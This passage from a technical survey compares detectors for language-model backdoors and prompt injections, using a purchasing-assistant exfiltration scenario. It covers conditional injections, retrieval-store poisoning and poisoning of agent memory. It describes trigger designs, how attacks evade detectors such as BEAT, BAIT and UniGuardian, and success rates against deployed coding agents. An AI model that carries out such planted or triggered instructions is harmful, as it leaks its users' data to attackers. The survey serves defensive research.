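| Qwen2 7B | 1.53 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.96 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.63 | 1.75 | 1.72 |

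The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones because each repeats its first instruction at the end. Discarding the examples with the highest perplexity would therefore tend to remove clean data and increase the share of poisoned data in what remains. The trigger is an ordinary English greeting in brackets, and removing it hardly changed the perplexity, so ONION's method would also have trouble finding it.

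### A backdoor detector tried on injections

Some backdoors, like the one triggered by "SUDO" described earlier, remove a model's refusals. The output depends on the harmful request, so a detector can't look for one particular text. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by checking whether the refusals disappear. Its detector, BEAT, uses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. BEAT attaches each incoming prompt to the probe, samples ten answers, and keeps only the first ten words of each. It then compares these with ten answers to the probe alone, using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least total change in meaning needed to turn one set of answers into the other. If the refusals have disappeared, the incoming prompt probably contains a trigger.

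BEAT needs only the model's text output, and the model's answers to the probe alone can be stored in advance. Across eight attacks on models including GPT-3.5 Turbo, BEAT averaged an AUROC of 99.6% and caught every triggered prompt at a false-positive rate of 5%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the AUROC fell to 93.7%, or to 96.5% with three probes.

Yi and colleagues also tested a simple detector, similar to UniGuardian, that deletes one word at a time and measures how much the answer changes. Its average AUROC was between 76% and 89%, depending on the attacks and the dataset, but it caught only 20% to 37% of triggered prompts at the same false-positive rate. One reason is that some triggers had several words. Another is that deleting the one dangerous word from a harmful request can turn a refusal into a helpful answer even when there is no trigger. UniGuardian masks several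 words at a time, which helps with multi-word triggers but not with the second problem. Lin and colleagues did not test UniGuardian on this type of backdoor.

Later results for BEAT vary widely. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.00 against an ordinary weight backdoor on two models, but adds that detection depends on the harmful text starting within the first few tokens. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT on five models and found it no better than chance on four. On the fifth, it caught 2% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, while random flagging at that rate would catch 5%. Some of these models had no safety training and tended to answer the probe even without the trigger, so there was no refusal for the trigger to remove.

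For injections, the best evidence comes from Shao and colleagues. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of such prompts, and joined them to BEAT's probe with the five separators described earlier. They tested an unpoisoned Llama 3 8B and two versions that PoisonedAlign had made more likely to follow injected instructions. The table gives the AUROC, then the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

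| Separator | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned through preference tuning | Poisoned through supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 (19%) | 0.71 (16%) | 0.35 (0%) |
| Line break | 0.64 (19%) | 0.77 (24%) | 0.41 (1%) |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.58 (10%) | 0.91 (58%) | 0.43 (0%) |
| False statement that the task is complete | 0.79 (33%) | 0.95 (73%) | 0.71 (5%) |
| Combined Attack | 0.93 (81%) | 0.99 (98%) | 0.85 (25%) |

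On the unpoisoned model, BEAT detects the Combined Attack well and the other attacks poorly, probably because the Combined Attack is the best at making a model ignore whatever came before it, including the probe. An attacker can choose a separator that BEAT misses, but those separators also tend to be less successful at hijacking the model.

The middle column has a surprising implication. Poisoning made the model more vulnerable to injections and, for the most part, made the injections easier to detect. Supervised tuning on similar poisoned data had the opposite effect, and with three of the separators the attacked prompts actually looked less suspicious than the clean ones. An operator who had measured BEAT on a clean model could not predict either result. The choice of harmful requests matters as well. With the order to ignore earlier instructions, BEAT caught 58% of attacks on the preference-tuned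 model, but 82% when the requests came from another collection. (The text of the paper attributes these two figures to the supervised version, but its results table has them under preference tuning.)

Yi and colleagues had more success with jailbreaks, which they call "natural backdoors" because one suffix or template can make a model answer many harmful requests. They report an average AUROC of over 96%, although jailbreaks arrive through the context and don't change the weights. BEAT therefore works on both triggers stored in the weights and triggers written into the context when they remove refusals. It would probably miss version A of the purchasing assistant attack, where the reference code sets off a forwarding command but leaves the model's refusals intact. In version B, BEAT might detect a strong separator, but it can't detect the request for the price list itself.

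### Scanning the model for a fixed text

BAIT examines the model before use, so it needs no suspicious prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that when a backdoor has a fixed output, the poisoned model tends to complete the attacker's text if given its first token after an ordinary prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a first token, over a range of ordinary prompts. The continuations normally vary with the prompt, so if one token leads to the same text every time, that text may be the attacker's.

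According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models and six types of attack and reported an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. In version A, BAIT might be able to find a command to forward the price list to a fixed address. No scan of this type can detect version B, because the attacker's email doesn't change the model's weights.

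PoisonedAlign falls between these cases because it changes the weights to make injections more effective. Shao and colleagues ran BAIT on models tuned with and without the poison. BAIT scores each model from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.90. After preference tuning, the clean model scored 0.9802 and the poisoned one 0.9798. After supervised tuning, the scores were 0.9457 and 0.9458. BAIT flagged all four models, and its scores barely distinguished the poisoned ones from the clean ones. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a fixed response for BAIT to find.

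A separate experiment supports this explanation. A Llama 2 model was trained with *bi-GRPO*, a method for planting backdoors, to answer harmful requests when "SUDO" appeared, and BAIT classified the model as harmless. *bi-GRPO* (2025) attributes the miss to the model's answers, which differ with each request. The trigger was conventional, so the varying output is the likely cause. Version C should also be hard for BAIT to detect, since its output varies with the injected instruction.

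A trigger can also defeat a detector by having no particular location. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the backdoor activates when the input is long enough, for example at 90 tokens or more. BAIT flagged neither the backdoored models nor the clean ones. *MetaBackdoor* also tested STRIP, which mixes each input with random text and measures how uncertain the model is about its first token. Mixing in text changes the length, and STRIP worked only when the longer copies reliably passed the threshold. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model looked almost the same as a clean one. UniGuardian replaces words without removing their positions, so the length stays about the same and the backdoor would probably remain active in every copy, leaving no unusual shift to detect.

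### When attacks are rare

On the unpoisoned model, BEAT at best caught 81% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 5%. If a company's assistants processed a million inputs, 100 of which contained such an attack, BEAT would catch 81 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 999,900 inputs, which is 49,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 618 would be real.

A higher detection rate would hardly help. Even if BEAT caught all 100 attacks, as it caught all the triggered prompts in its developers' tests, it would still raise 49,995 false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one clean input in 12,000, for half of the alarms to be real. Most of these experiments used only a few hundred clean prompts, too few to measure a rate that low.

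A company could add a second detector and raise an alarm only when both agree. If the second had the same error rates and the two made mistakes independently, the pair would raise about 2,500 false alarms but catch only 66 attacks. Their mistakes would probably not be independent, because detectors of this type all react to inputs that change the model's behavior, and a legitimate instruction in a supplier's email can do that too.

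The company can also reduce the work each alarm creates. No one could investigate 50,000 emails by hand, but the assistant could lose its permission to send files while it handles a flagged email. A person would then have to approve any outgoing file for one ordinary email in twenty, which may be tolerable if few emails require sending a file. The same response works for a reference code and an injected instruction. It does not prevent harm in the answer itself, which was the reason for wanting a detector.

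### Attackers who know about the detector

Attackers who design their text around a known defense have broken many published defenses against prompt injection. Lin and colleagues tested UniGuardian against one form of adaptation, using a model trained to make harmful requests sound more innocent but still work. UniGuardian's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.67. Asking a language model to judge each prompt did better, at 0.81, because the rewritten requests still named obviously dangerous things. That advantage might not carry over to the purchasing assistant, where a polite request to copy someone in on the latest price list contains no alarming words.

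The requests were rewritten to make them subtler, and the paper describes no attempt to lower the suspicion score directly. An attacker who wanted to lower it could start by repeating the request. If an email made the same request in three places, masking a few words would rarely disable all three. The test with two codes suggests that UniGuardian might still detect a small shift, but those codes came from a backdoor, where its scores are highest.

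## Do trained classifiers and readings of the model's internals work on both?

Some detectors need only one pass over the text, whereas UniGuardian has to process many altered copies of each email. Many of these single-pass detectors are small classifiers that screen each email before the purchasing assistant reads it. They are trained on labeled examples of attacked and clean text. Other single-pass detectors use the numbers the assistant's own model computes while processing the email.

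Researchers have built such detectors for both threats, but nearly always for one at a time. Before asking whether a detector trained on injections also works on backdoors, it makes sense to check the easier case of whether it works on injections unlike those it was trained on.

### Injection detectors on unfamiliar injections

Often it doesn't. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen downloadable classifiers on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. For AgentDojo, Liu replayed each task's correct tool calls without a language model, once with injections planted in the simulated environment and once without. Any tool output that differed between the runs contained injected text. For τ-bench, Liu added instructions to product names in the online shop's catalog. The table shows the percentage of injections that six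 of the classifiers caught when their thresholds allowed 1% false alarms.

| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5 | 73.8 | 90.8 |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo, and Wolf Defender did almost the reverse. Liu measured the agreement between rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. False alarms were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to the harmless message "Password updated." At its default threshold, it would have interrupted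 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack.

Liu then checked whether the classifiers' training data overlapped with the benchmarks. PIGuard's published data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. Liu used the test half for these scores, and none of its attacks appear in PIGuard's data, so PIGuard hadn't simply memorized them. But the attacks in both halves come from the same source and are inserted into the same kinds of emails and tables.

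PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in the τ-bench catalog, though only as short separate prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, but the training data included instructions hidden in documents and tool results.

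Liu concludes that a classifier works on inputs with the same form as its training data, and that whether it has seen the attack text before matters much less. The evidence is consistent with this, but only two developers published enough data to check, and nine unseen instructions are a small sample. Form may not explain everything, because Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks even though its documentation mentions no agent-style training data.

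A classifier trained on injections has even less evidence to use in version A, because the reference code is dangerous only to the poisoned model, which the classifier never runs. Someone would first have to find the code and add it to the filter, as Shen and colleagues did with recovered triggers. In version C, the email contains a readable instruction, so a classifier might catch it no matter how badly the attacker had poisoned the assistant.

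### Attention to a trigger and attention to the task

A detector that reads the internals of the assistant's own model avoids this problem in principle, because a poisoned model has to process the code differently from other text at some point. The detector could look for this difference in the model's attention heads, for example. Each layer has several heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw information from, and tokens with more weight contribute more to the head's output.

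In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) examined backdoors in BERT, an older kind of language model, which they had trained to judge whether reviews were positive. In some attention heads, the largest weight for most tokens was on a telling word such as "brilliant". Adding a trigger such as "entirely" moved the largest weights to the trigger. On film reviews, at least one such head shifted in 79% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. Among heads that focused on punctuation and boundary markers, the figures were 86% and 1%. Switching off the affected heads made the models more accurate on poisoned reviews, so the shift probably helps cause the wrong answers.

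If the trigger is a whole sentence, attention to it is spread over many tokens and no single token stands out. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, therefore compared the model's attention heads with each other. For each head, they recorded the attention weight from each answer token to each prompt token. They then calculated how similar these patterns were between pairs of heads, with 1 meaning identical. In a Llama 2 model whose trigger was a sentence structure, the 99th percentile of similarity rose from 0.885 on clean prompts to 0.972 on triggered ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that the trigger is such an easy cue that many heads rely on it and ignore the rest of the text.

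Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a "double triangle" pattern in the attention of backdoored models. According to AI News, the model processes the trigger almost independently of the text around it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the output also becomes much less random. This resembles the entropy lull that Pang and colleagues found in both backdoors and injections.

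For prompt injection, *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how much attention the user's instruction loses from the prompt's last token, which has the most direct influence on the answer. In clean prompts, some attention heads directed much of this token's attention to the user's instruction, but in attacked prompts that attention shifted to the injected instruction. The user's instruction kept less attention under more successful types of attack.

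Their detector, also called Attention Tracker, uses only the heads where this difference is large. To find them, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding an order to ignore the earlier instruction. They kept a head if

m_clean − 4s_clean > m_attack + 4s_attack

where m is the average weight on the user's instruction and s is its standard deviation. For example, a head with an average of 0.60 and a deviation of 0.03 on clean prompts, and 0.25 and 0.04 on attacked ones, passes because 0.48 is more than 0.41. The detector averages the weight on the instruction over these heads and raises an alarm if the result, called the focus score, is too low. The model computes these weights anyway, so the check adds almost no work.

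These detectors measure different quantities. Lyu and colleagues track the attention weight that a trigger gains from all the other tokens. Jin and colleagues track how much the attention heads agree while the model writes its answer. Hung and colleagues track the attention weight that the user's task loses just before the answer begins.

### Attention Tracker on agents

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on tasks for agents. They also built an alternative, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one the weight

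w = (m_attack − m_clean) / (v_attack + v_clean)

Here m is the head's average focus score and v is its variance. The full formula has a small extra term for stability. A head counts for more if its score differs clearly between attacked and clean prompts, in either direction. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five models, for two kinds of training data.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, artificial sentences | AttnDA, artificial sentences | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
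|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker worked well on single prompts but was close to chance on AgentDojo, where the tool results are long and structured. Training on AgentDojo examples helped AttnDA a great deal, but when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other three benchmarks, its AUROC on AgentDojo was at most 0.65. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact values are uncertain.

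For one model, they also examined individual attention heads. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads attended more to the user's task during an attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards these heads because it is based on the assumption that attention to the task falls. On the other benchmarks, such heads contributed almost nothing to AttnDA's score. The drop in attention that Hung and colleagues found is therefore not common to all injections, let alone to both injections and backdoors.

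### Why the resemblance proves little

The weights in an attention head always add up to 1, so anything that gains attention takes it from something else. Suppose a head in the purchasing assistant gives 0.5 of its weight to the user's request and 0.5 to the emails. If a reference code takes 0.4 and everything else shrinks in proportion, the request is left with 0.3. An injected instruction that took 0.4 would have the same effect, and so would a legitimate line in capitals about a delayed shipment. Finding that a trigger captures attention and that a task loses it therefore doesn't show that the same process is behind both.

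By this arithmetic, Attention Tracker might detect version A if the code draws attention in the heads the detector uses, but no one appears to have tested this. Hung and colleagues cite the work on BERT as another attention-based detector, but they treat backdoors as a separate threat that depends on access to training.

The evidence for one mechanism would be stronger if, in a single poisoned model, the same heads responded to a trigger and to an injected instruction, and switching them off stopped both attacks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) ran part of this experiment on models of three sizes, using triggers that switch the output to another language. Some of the heads that responded to the triggers were ones the models normally use to represent the output language. In this respect, a backdoor resembles an injection, since both use abilities the model already has.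 But the paper compared the triggers with ordinary text in that language. Comparing a trigger with a plain instruction to answer in German would test the one-threat view more directly.

That result is also a problem for detectors, because a trigger that uses normal components may leave nothing abnormal to find. An attacker who controls the training can also shape how the model attends to the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a training method that makes the backdoor more effective by concentrating attention on the trigger in a few heads, yet the resulting models still look like clean ones on several overall measures of attention. To avoid detection, the sender of an injected email, who can't change the weights, would have to find wording that keeps the focus score high.

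### Probes on activations

Attention weights show where a model gets its information. The information itself is in the activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes for each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers, often a weighted sum and a threshold.

*Get my drift?* (2024) introduced an early probe for injections, TaskTracker. It records the activations twice, after the model has read only the user's task and again after it has read the outside text as well:

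d = a(task and outside text) − a(task)

The probe learns to tell from d whether the outside text contained another task. For the purchasing assistant, an email about delivery dates should change the activations differently from an email containing an instruction. It is unclear how an email with a reference code would change them. That email contains no second task, but a poisoned model might represent the forwarding internally as if it were one.

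Later probes, like the text classifiers, do worse on unfamiliar data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.996. When Fomin tested the probe on each dataset after leaving it out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For three other models, it fell from over 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.92. Some results were far from these averages. With the same threshold, the probe on the Llama model caught 98.9% of the attacks from InjecAgent, while the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

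One possible reason is that several of the datasets contain only attacks or only clean prompts, so a probe can score well by recognizing the dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that seemed most specific to certain datasets barely changed the results, so this explanation is incomplete.

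Kawasaki and Lee also tested a simple activation probe. Its AUROC averaged only 0.58 when it was trained on one benchmark and tested on another. Fomin's probes were trained on many more datasets at once, which may be why they did better on new ones. If so, a probe meant to detect both injections and backdoors would need many examples of both.

Some probes aim to detect attempted attacks as well as successful ones. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a probe for recordings of agents at work, in which the attacked examples contain an injection that the agent did not carry out. A failed backdoor would leave much less to detect, since a reference code meant as a trigger is ordinary text if the model ignores it.

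Probes need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside the rented one and applying the probe to that. This could work for version B but should fail for version A, because the smaller model doesn't have the backdoor.

### Features that several backdoors share

The best evidence for a common internal sign comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' work on features that different backdoors share. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero at any moment. Each number measures one feature, which ideally corresponds to a single concept.

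To find the features involved in a backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy and calculated

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. Because the prompts were identical, any difference had to come from the weights. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model answer harmful requests, one made it print a threatening sentence, and one made it refuse to work without a password. For each, they kept the ten features that had changed the most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

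The researchers then tested these five features on other backdoors by adding each feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. The table shows results for three of the features. "Suppressed" is the percentage reduction in attack success on prompts with the trigger, and "amplified" is the percentage of clean prompts that produced the attacker's behavior.

| Backdoor | F3459 suppressed | F3459 amplified | F25828 suppressed | F25828 amplified | F33881 suppressed | F33881 amplified |
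|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 | 1 | 100 | 39 | 44 | 11 |
| Harmful advice for one country | 14 | 78 | 81 | 0 | 79 | 13 |
| Misjudging reviews, by fine-tuning | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 96 | 76 |
| Misjudging reviews, by weight editing | 22 | 10 | 5 | 13 | 42 | 30 |

For every backdoor made by fine-tuning, suppressing a single feature could stop most of the attack, although it wasn't always the same feature. The backdoor in the last row was made by changing selected weights directly. Suppressing any one of the five features reduced its success by at most 42%, and none of them produced its behavior on more than 30% of clean prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that this backdoor only partly uses the shared features.

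The suppression results are more convincing than the amplification results, because pushing a model into bad behavior is evidently easy and reveals little about how a particular backdoor works. The researchers also tried a general direction for misbehavior, derived from simple yes-or-no questions without any trigger. Amplifying it produced the attacker's behavior on 99% to 100% of clean prompts for the last three backdoors in the table, including the one made by weight editing, but suppressing it hardly helped against either of the backdoors that misjudged reviews.

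Another experiment blocked the shared features during fine-tuning on poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%. It did little in some other cases, such as the country backdoor on a small Gemma model, where the rate fell from 32% to 29%.

The features worked less well as detectors. The researchers trained a classifier on the backdoor for harmful requests and tested it on the other backdoors without retraining. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The best single feature did better on all but one model, reaching up to 0.87, but a defender would have to know in advance which feature to use.

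Mahmoud and colleagues think the features may represent a switch from one mode of behavior to another. If that is right, an injected instruction should activate them too. Their selection method can't test this, because with a prompt injection the two models would be identical and every Δᵢ would be zero. Once the features are known, researchers could measure them while a clean model reads an injected email, but no one appears to have done this.

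There are reasons to doubt that reading a model's internals would work on both poisoning and injection. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but often had no influence on the output. So even if the same features responded to triggers and injections, that alone wouldn't establish a common cause. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful prompt moved its activations towards those of a harmless one. A probe trained to detect harmful prompts could therefore give lower scores to those with the trigger than to those without it.

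### The missing test

No published study appears to have trained a probe on backdoors and tested it on prompt injections, or the reverse. The closest is *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes AbnorDetector, a system that finds the layers that react most to an attack and trains a classifier on their activations. Its average accuracy was 97.4% on jailbreaks, 92.0% on backdoors and 82.7% on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The researchers trained a separate classifier for each problem and included no prompt injections. The same method can evidently be adapted to different problems, but the experiment does not show that a classifier trained for one works on another.

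A proper test would use one poisoned model and one set of emails, with each email in a clean version, a version with the trigger and a version with an injected instruction. Researchers would train a probe on the clean and triggered versions and test it on the injected ones, then repeat the experiment with the two attacks swapped. The emails should be the same throughout because, as Fomin found, a probe can otherwise learn to recognize the dataset. The test should also include harmless instructions and unfamiliar codes, since a probe that reacts to any unusual text would seem to detect both attacks.

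Until someone runs this test, the evidence for detectors that work on both attacks comes almost entirely from methods that monitor the model's output or measure how predictable the text is. In the table, single numbers and ranges are AUROC unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Built for | Tested on the other attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGuardian, by Lin and colleagues | Both | Yes | 0.94–1.00 on backdoors, 0.75–0.90 on injections |
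| DualSentinel, by Pang and colleagues | Both | Yes | Entropy fell close to zero in both attacks |
| BEAT, by Yi and colleagues | Backdoors that remove refusals | Yes | 0.996 on average on backdoors, 0.58–0.93 on injections into an unpoisoned model |
| Perplexity (ONION) | Backdoors | Yes | 0.58–0.71 on the "cf" backdoor, 0.19–0.33 on injections |
| PIGuard, as tested by Liu | Injections | No | Caught 95.1% on BIPIA and 2.1% on AgentDojo |
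| Attention Tracker, by Hung and colleagues | Injections | No | 0.97 on single prompts, 0.57 on AgentDojo |
| AttnDA, by Kawasaki and Lee | Injections | No | 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on it, at most 0.65 otherwise |
| TaskTracker, from *Get my drift?* | Injections | No | No result for backdoors |
| Activation probes, by Fomin | Injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests | No | 0.83–0.92 on datasets left out of training |
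| Attention to triggers, by Lyu and colleagues | Backdoors | No | Attention shifted in 79% of backdoored and 10% of clean models |
| Similarity between heads, by Jin and colleagues | Backdoors | No | Similarity rose when the trigger was present |
| Shared features, by Mahmoud and colleagues | Backdoors | No | 0.60–0.81 on backdoors left out of training |
| AbnorDetector, by Zhou and colleagues | Backdoors, jailbreaks and hallucinations | No | 92.0% accuracy on backdoors, with a separate classifier for each problem |

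## Instructions that wait: conditional injections, retrieval stores and agent memory

Some attacks have features of both a backdoor and a prompt injection. In version D of the purchasing assistant attack, a supplier's email contains an instruction to send the price list to an outside address once the buyer says "thanks". The assistant summarizes the email as usual, then sends the list when the buyer later thanks it. This is a prompt injection because the weights are clean and the instruction is readable. But like a backdoor, it stays inactive until a trigger appears. An operator who tested only the assistant's immediate response to the email would find nothing wrong.

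### Commands that take effect later

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, describe the structure of such a conditional injection, which they call an explosive prompt:

injected text = pattern(j, c, t, p)

Here p is the payload, t is the trigger, c is a condition word such as "if" or "when", and j is optional text that persuades the model to cooperate. The pattern is a sentence template that puts these parts in order. The definition requires the text to leave the user's current task undisturbed and produce the attacker's tool calls only when a later message contains t. The backdoor formula describes the same behavior, but here the rule is in the conversation instead of the weights. The Plan-of-Thought attack also kept its rule in the context, but its attacker had to write the agent's system prompt, whereas this attack needs only one retrieved document.

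The researchers wrote 896 pairs of injections for AgentDojo. Both injections in a pair had the same goal and appeared in the same document, but one was a plain command and the other was a command conditional on a trigger. In each test, the agent first did a task that involved reading the document, then received a harmless message containing the trigger. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the agent made the harmful tool call at either point.

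| Model | Plain command | Conditional injection |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The plain commands could still have taken effect at the second message, but none did. Thanks and goodbyes were the best triggers. On Grok they worked 59.6% of the time, compared with at most 19.3% for other kinds. This may be partly because a closing message gives the agent no new task to compete with the waiting instruction.

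Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that a conditional injection adds to the user's request instead of overriding it, so models trained to resist overrides don't recognize it. They also conclude that conditional injections increase exposure most in the models that best resist plain commands. The two Qwen models are exceptions, since they resisted every plain command and almost every conditional one.

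The researchers then tried nine deployed agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google Assistant. For the coding agents, they hid the text in a software project's description file and counted a test as successful when planted data reached their server. Conditional injections succeeded in 43% to 83% of tests, depending on the agent, while plain commands succeeded in at most 3%. With only 30 tests per agent, the true rate for the agent at 43% could be from 27% to 61%. Most of the agents ran small or fast models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers acknowledge that a better-written plain command might have narrowed the gap.

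### What training against injections missed

Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained with SecAlign's method, followed none of the plain commands in these tests but still carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones, compared with 27.3% without that training. Every failure came after the trigger, and Szczepaniak and colleagues explain that the instruction was in the untrusted data section when the model first read it but had become part of the trusted conversation history by the next turn. If so, a harness that kept old documents marked as untrusted might help, although the researchers did not test this. Further training on conditional examples reduced the attack success rate to 9.6%.

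Detectors improved much more with such training. The table shows the share of conditional injections that three existing detectors caught in a set of documents at a 1% false-positive rate. It also shows the share of attacks that still succeeded when the detectors screened an agent's tool results. Without a detector, 34.3% of attacks succeeded.

| Detector | Caught, as released | Caught, retrained | Attacks succeeding, as released | Attacks succeeding, retrained |
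|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 87.8% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 89.5% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 99.2% | 9.7% | 29.2% |

PIShield, a probe on a model's activations, got worse on the agent because the researchers retrained it on shortened texts and then applied it to long ones. The other two detectors improved on both tests. But the same generator produced the training and test attacks, so the figures don't measure how well the detectors would handle an attacker who words the condition differently.

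The researchers also built their own detector, DeFuse, which scores every 15-word stretch of a document and uses the highest score. It reduced the success rate to 3.0% at a 5% false-positive rate. When every building block of the test attacks was new, it caught 88%. Its weakness is long documents. If each stretch has a probability p of a false alarm, and the stretches are independent, a clean document with N of them has a probability of

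1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For a 2,000-word contract with 402 overlapping stretches and p = 1%, that is 98%. An operator would therefore need a stricter threshold for longer documents.

SecAlign and the retrained detectors have opposite strengths. SecAlign stopped all the plain commands, whereas 8% to 13% of them still succeeded against the retrained Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard. Phrasing a command as a future condition helps it get past the model's training, but also produces a long, distinctive sentence that a classifier can learn to recognize. A company would therefore benefit from using both.

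### Retrieval first, then belief

The instruction in version D disappears when the conversation ends, unless the attacker puts it somewhere the assistant will look again. One such place is a retrieval store, the collection of documents or past records that the harness searches for relevant passages. Poisoning a store takes two steps, because the attacker's passage has to be retrieved and then has to influence the model. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, write the attacker's problem as

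maximize the average of cos(E(q), E(k)), subject to LLM(q, retrieved entries) = a

Here q is a user's query, k is the text under which the store files the poisoned entry, and a is the action the attacker wants. E turns a text into an embedding, and the cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The average is over the queries the attacker is targeting. A poisoned passage, such as a false statement about steel prices, is harmless if the search never returns it or the model disregards it.

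PoisonedRAG, an early attack of this type, showed that a few well-chosen documents could control a model's answers. AgentPoison (2024) added a trigger, a string of words chosen by search to move any query containing it into a region of the embedding space that held only poisoned entries. Queries without the trigger retrieved normal entries. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) reports that AgentPoison achieved its goal 62.6% of the time. As with the Plan-of-Thought attack, an operator can repair the agent by deleting the planted text, which here is a database entry.

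The second step depends on whether the passage contains an instruction, such as "send the payment here", or a false fact, such as "our bank account has changed". Training a model to ignore instructions in data does nothing against the false fact. In StruQ's and SecAlign's training examples, the right answer comes from the data section, and an assistant that disregarded the documents it retrieved would be useless. The bank account sentence also looks the same whether it is true or false. A rule that allows payments only to approved accounts would stop this fraud, but it wouldn't correct a false delivery date in a summary.

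### What an agent decides to remember

An agent's long-term memory is a retrieval store that the agent itself writes to, so an outsider can add to it without access to the database. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways this happens. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something. It may follow an instruction in its system prompt to save anything useful. It may save a summary when its context fills up or the session ends. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

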